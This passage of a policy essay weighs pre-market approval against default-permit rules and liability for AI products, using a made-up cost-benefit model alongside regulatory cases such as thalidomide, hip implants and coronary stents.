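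Builders can also have good reasons to keep a design fixed. In April 2026 Westinghouse submitted a revision of its AP1000, a large light-water reactor, to match the units already built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Nuclear News' *Westinghouse submits AP1000 design revision to NRC* (2026) quotes the NRC as expecting "few, if any, new changes." Westinghouse's suppliers and workers can apply what they learned at Vogtle only if the next plant is much the same. A company might therefore repeat an approved design even if changing it required no paperwork.

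#### Software under construction rules

Congress waited seven years for Part 53. Reactors run for decades, so the rule can still shape most of the plants that companies will build. A rule on how developers build AI systems could be out of date before it took effect. Compute thresholds already risk becoming outdated as model training grows more efficient.

But software makers can also adapt to a bad rule much faster than reactor developers can. Tesla met UNECE's steering limits with a Europe-only update to Autosteer, and could remove the restrictions with another update if the rule changed. A reactor developer has to choose a coolant years before applying for a license, and cannot replace it with an update. For software, rules that name a construction are therefore more likely to limit what a product does in one country than to stop its maker from developing a different design.

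## When an approval requirement is worth the delay

An approval rule that holds back some designs may still be worth having if it keeps enough harmful products off the market. The simple calculation below uses made-up numbers to illustrate what determines whether the rule is worthwhile.

### A comparison with made-up numbers

Suppose a new product is harmful with probability p. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth b a year for T years. If it is harmful, it does harm worth h a year for D years, until somebody discovers the problem and withdraws it. A review before sale takes R years, catches a share s of harmful products and wrongly rejects a share f of safe ones.

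Under default-permit, the product goes on sale at once. Under default-deny, it waits for the review, which prevents the harm from the bad products it catches. But people lose the benefits of a safe product for R years, or for all T years if the reviewers wrongly reject it. Default-deny does better when

p × s × h × D > (1 − p) × b × [R + f × (T − R)]

Suppose b is 10, h is 200, T is 10 years, and the review and the discovery of harm each take one year. Suppose also that the review catches 80% of harmful products and rejects 10% of safe ones. The left side is then 160p and the right side is 19(1 − p), which are equal when p is about 0.11. The review is therefore worthwhile if more than about one in nine such products is harmful.

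The year's delay accounts for 10 of the 19 units of loss, and wrongly rejecting one safe product in ten accounts for the other 9.

Now suppose the product fits no approved category and the law has no exception route. The authority refuses it without examining it. This stops every harmful product but also every safe one, so s and f both equal 1, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.33. The table gives the average result of each policy:

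| Chance that the product is harmful | Permit by default | Review first | Refuse without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 75 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 57 | 0 |
| 50% | −50 | 21 | 0 |
| 80% | −140 | −16 | 0 |

With these numbers, reviewing is the best policy when the chance of harm is between about 11% and 67%. Without an exception route, nobody can review an unlisted product in that range, so legislators have to choose between allowing all such products and banning them all.

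### Slow detection and lasting harm

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the first example | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Somebody stops the harm after about five weeks | 54% |
| Nobody discovers the harm for five years | 2.3% |
| The yearly harm is ten times as large | 1.2% |
| The review takes three months | 7% |
| The review catches only 40% of harmful products | 19% |

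If an AI agent puts a file in the wrong folder, someone can notice and move it back within minutes, so prior approval makes sense only if it takes almost no time or effort, as with an automated check. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for approval in the same way as a very long D, because the harm continues after the product is gone.

Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for about four years before its maker withdrew it in November 1961. The American licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960, but the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence and held up approval for 14 months, until doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, cite the case as one where precaution prevented severe harm. They also give an opposite example: the United States banned cyclamate sweeteners, but other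 countries found little evidence that they were harmful.

The proof that thalidomide was dangerous came from countries that had let people take it. If every country had waited as the United States did, someone would have had to run the right tests to find the danger, because the delay alone would not have revealed it.

Reviewers can also ask the wrong question. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial, because it judged the implant substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. The joint could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR implants in August 2010, surgeons had put about 93,000 of them into patients worldwide. British registry data showed that roughly one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years.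 A related ASR implant, used for hip resurfacing, needed full premarket approval in the United States and never got it.

In the calculation, the comparison with older implants had an s close to zero for this defect, and D was about five years. The FDA applied its default-deny rule, but the comparison did not measure how the new joint would wear inside a patient.

### What the calculation leaves out

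Nobody knows p, the probability of disaster, for a new AI capability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the risks of AI as a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot put reliable numbers on the probabilities, and concludes that governments should give more attention to responding after harm occurs. That approach works well where someone can stop the harm quickly, but badly where D is long, and in those cases the break-even point is very low. A regulator may not be able to say whether the chance of a disaster is 3% or 10%, but if the break-even point is 1%, requiring approval is worth the delay either way.

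This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough harm can justify reviewing, or even refusing, almost anything. Regulators should therefore demand a plausible account of how the harm would happen before they rely on its size.

The calculation also assumes honest testing, although the company seeking approval usually supplies much of the evidence. Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about a bad simulator result shows how s can fall without the regulator noticing. Companies might also avoid looking for harm. Figueroa and colleagues model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, under a regulator that acts only after the product is on sale. When the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, the firm has no reason to investigate, because finding harm can only lead to fines. Figueroa and colleagues conclude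 that regulators may sometimes need the power to ban a product without proof of harm, so that firms have a reason to produce evidence.

Default-deny gives companies a reason to produce evidence from the start, because they cannot sell without it. It does not give them a reason to report bad results, so the authority still needs to run some tests itself or check the raw data.

The last assumption is that people learn nothing from using the product except whether to withdraw it. Economists disagree about how much this matters for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a powerful technology that might cause a disaster and that some industries could not give up afterward. In their model, people become more confident as time passes without a disaster, however few of them use the technology, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster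 later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, adoption should be slower when progress is faster. This is because the danger rises with the benefits, and a short wait gives up little compared with the large gains still to come. Where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

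Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that harms appear only when people use the technology, so people learn nothing about them by waiting. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years and, if harmful, does damage of 4 in each year of use. Using it for a single year is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, it is worth trying as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. If they cannot stop, Gans finds reasons for caution, though a small first release can still be worth its risk.

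Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps novices with the steps toward a biological weapon before its release. But chatbots in secondary schools, which Acemoglu and Lensman give as an example of a use that may be hard to reverse, fit Gans's assumption better than theirs, because nobody can find out whether chatbots harm learning until some students use them. A trial in a few dozen schools would produce that evidence while limiting the damage. Caps such as the EU's limit of 1,500 driverless vehicles per type can do the same if somebody collects the data.

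### Could the threat of lawsuits replace approval?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if it needs nobody's permission. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Companies usually understand their own products better than officials do, which favors liability. Cost also favors liability, because courts deal only with the products that cause harm. Regulation can be necessary when a company could not pay for the harm or might not be sued.

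Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the problem mathematically. A company facing only liability chooses its precautions to minimize

cost of precautions + chance of accident × chance of a lawsuit × (harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Society would rather minimize

cost of precautions + chance of accident × harm

Suppose a company with $50 million in assets could cause $1 billion in harm, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $40 million but the company's expected payments by at most $2 million, so the company will not buy it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this case, in which a firm cannot pay everything it owes. Large firms can have the problem too if they can do more damage than they are worth.

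In the 1983 model, the regulator cannot observe how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lenient for the most dangerous. Combining regulation with liability is often best. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. If victims rarely sue or companies have few assets, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

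For AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know their models better than officials do, and the largest could pay for most ordinary accidents. But *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars commonly argue that AI's harms can go unnoticed and are hard to measure. If a biased program ranks a job applicant last, the applicant will probably never find out and so will never sue. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for hidden harms and for disasters too big for any company to pay for. It is much weaker when, say, an accounting agent pays the wrong supplier, because the customer will notice and the software company can afford to cover the loss.

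Insurance might close part of the gap, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to demand safeguards. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can influence only the risks that developers are legally liable for.

Liability can also hold back useful products. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from starting anything new. Regulation could lead to more innovation if meeting a safety standard protected a company from some or all liability. But the protection would also cover products whose dangers the standard had missed. Rogers found signs of this problem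 in medical devices, where safety seemed to improve once makers could no longer use FDA compliance as a defense.

### Evidence from coronary stents

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) is the best attempt to measure whether a real delay was worthwhile. It covers the use of stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart, in American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Both places required evidence of safety, but the United States also required evidence of effectiveness, which usually meant a large randomized trial.

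| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both places | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Products with a published clinical trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% |
| Average patients in a published trial | 280 for those sold only in the EU | 1,313 |

European doctors had more stents to choose from than American doctors did, but less information about them. Of the stent products sold in the EU, 81% never reached the United States, though these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

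Grennan and Town tested whether doctors learned from the additional trials by comparing stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that were not. The stents in trials each had a share of European use that became steadier over time and rose on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. The other stents showed neither pattern. Doctors had learned almost nothing measurable about a stent's quality from its sale in Europe, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

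Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would maximize total benefit, counting the value to patients and manufacturers' profits after trial costs. The best policy required trials 16–17 months longer than the EU required, and adopting it could have raised the EU's total benefit by 4–6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Stents reached the United States an average of 10 months after Europe, or 17 months for drug-coated stents.

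Those gains don't include the value of what Europe learned for free from American trials. When Grennan and Town included it, the gains fell by more than half, and under one set of assumptions they were indistinguishable from zero. If the United States had dropped its additional trials, Europe would have lost 6.4% of its total benefit. A country can therefore do well with a lenient approval rule as long as another large market requires more trials.

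Monitoring after sale could do better than either system. In the best case, where doctors learned as much from it as from clinical trials and it cost nothing extra, regulators would not need the longer trials at all, and total benefit would rise by 15–18%. Current AI rules already rely heavily on monitoring after release, but *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats whether this works in practice as an open question. A chatbot's maker can store every conversation cheaply, but it is much harder to find out whether a user who asked about chest pain went to a hospital.

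#### Would the result hold for other products?

Grennan and Town warn against applying their numbers to other products, and their calculations show how easily the best policy changes. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, the best policy would have been close to the European one. If trials had been a fifth as informative, almost no additional testing would have been worthwhile. If no older stents had been available, the best additional trial would have lasted 7–8 months instead of 16–17, because patients would have had more to gain from getting new ones sooner.

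The average quality of new stents also barely changed over the decade, so patients who waited did not miss much. Specialists who read trial results chose the products. The study had no data on a market without safety rules, and it did not count stents that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

AI differs on nearly all of these points. A model can be out of date within months, so a 17-month wait would be hard to justify for a writing assistant. But most users cannot judge a technical report, so they have more need of someone else to check the product. AI systems may also vary more in quality than stents did, which would make testing more valuable.

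In a later simulation based on the same market, Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck (2024), in *Regulating New Product Testing*, let companies decide how much to test. With no rule, companies did some testing to win customers, and total benefit reached 63% of the best attainable level. It rose to 93% when every company had to run a minimum amount of testing, but only to 78% when products needed good enough results to be approved, partly because the most promising products could then pass with little testing. For products with expert buyers, requiring a minimum amount of testing may be better than requiring a particular result. This is less likely to work for a consumer app, or for a model that could harm people who never chose to use it.

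### What has to happen during the wait

A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make the product safer or the decision better. The simplest way to do this is to gather evidence. Before imposing a wait, regulators should be able to name the tests they will run and the results that would lead them to refuse permission or attach conditions. When a device application sits in a European certifier's queue for six months, the wait adds to R without improving s.

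A delay can also give people time to prepare defenses, which the calculation at the start leaves out. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the companies that maintain browsers and banking systems can use it for a month before anyone else, they can repair many of those flaws before attackers find them. With the earlier numbers, a one-month wait that rejected nothing but halved the yearly harm would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were above 0.8%. But the defenders need access to the model during that month, or they will not know what to repair. The advantage also ends when another developer releases a similar model, so a long delay for one company may achieve little more than a short one.

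Finally, officials can use the delay to write better rules. The FDA's review of IDx-DR produced a category that four companies have since used, so several products benefited from one wait. Stern found that approvals became faster after the FDA published guidelines, which suggests that this kind of work keeps helping later applicants. The months of argument over Tesla's system also led to a reduction in how far above the speed limit drivers could set it.

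The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules differs from a delay under default-deny because companies can keep selling the systems in the meantime. The burden of slow rule-writing therefore falls on people such as job applicants, rather than on companies and their customers. If a hiring program is biased, each month of postponement adds to D.
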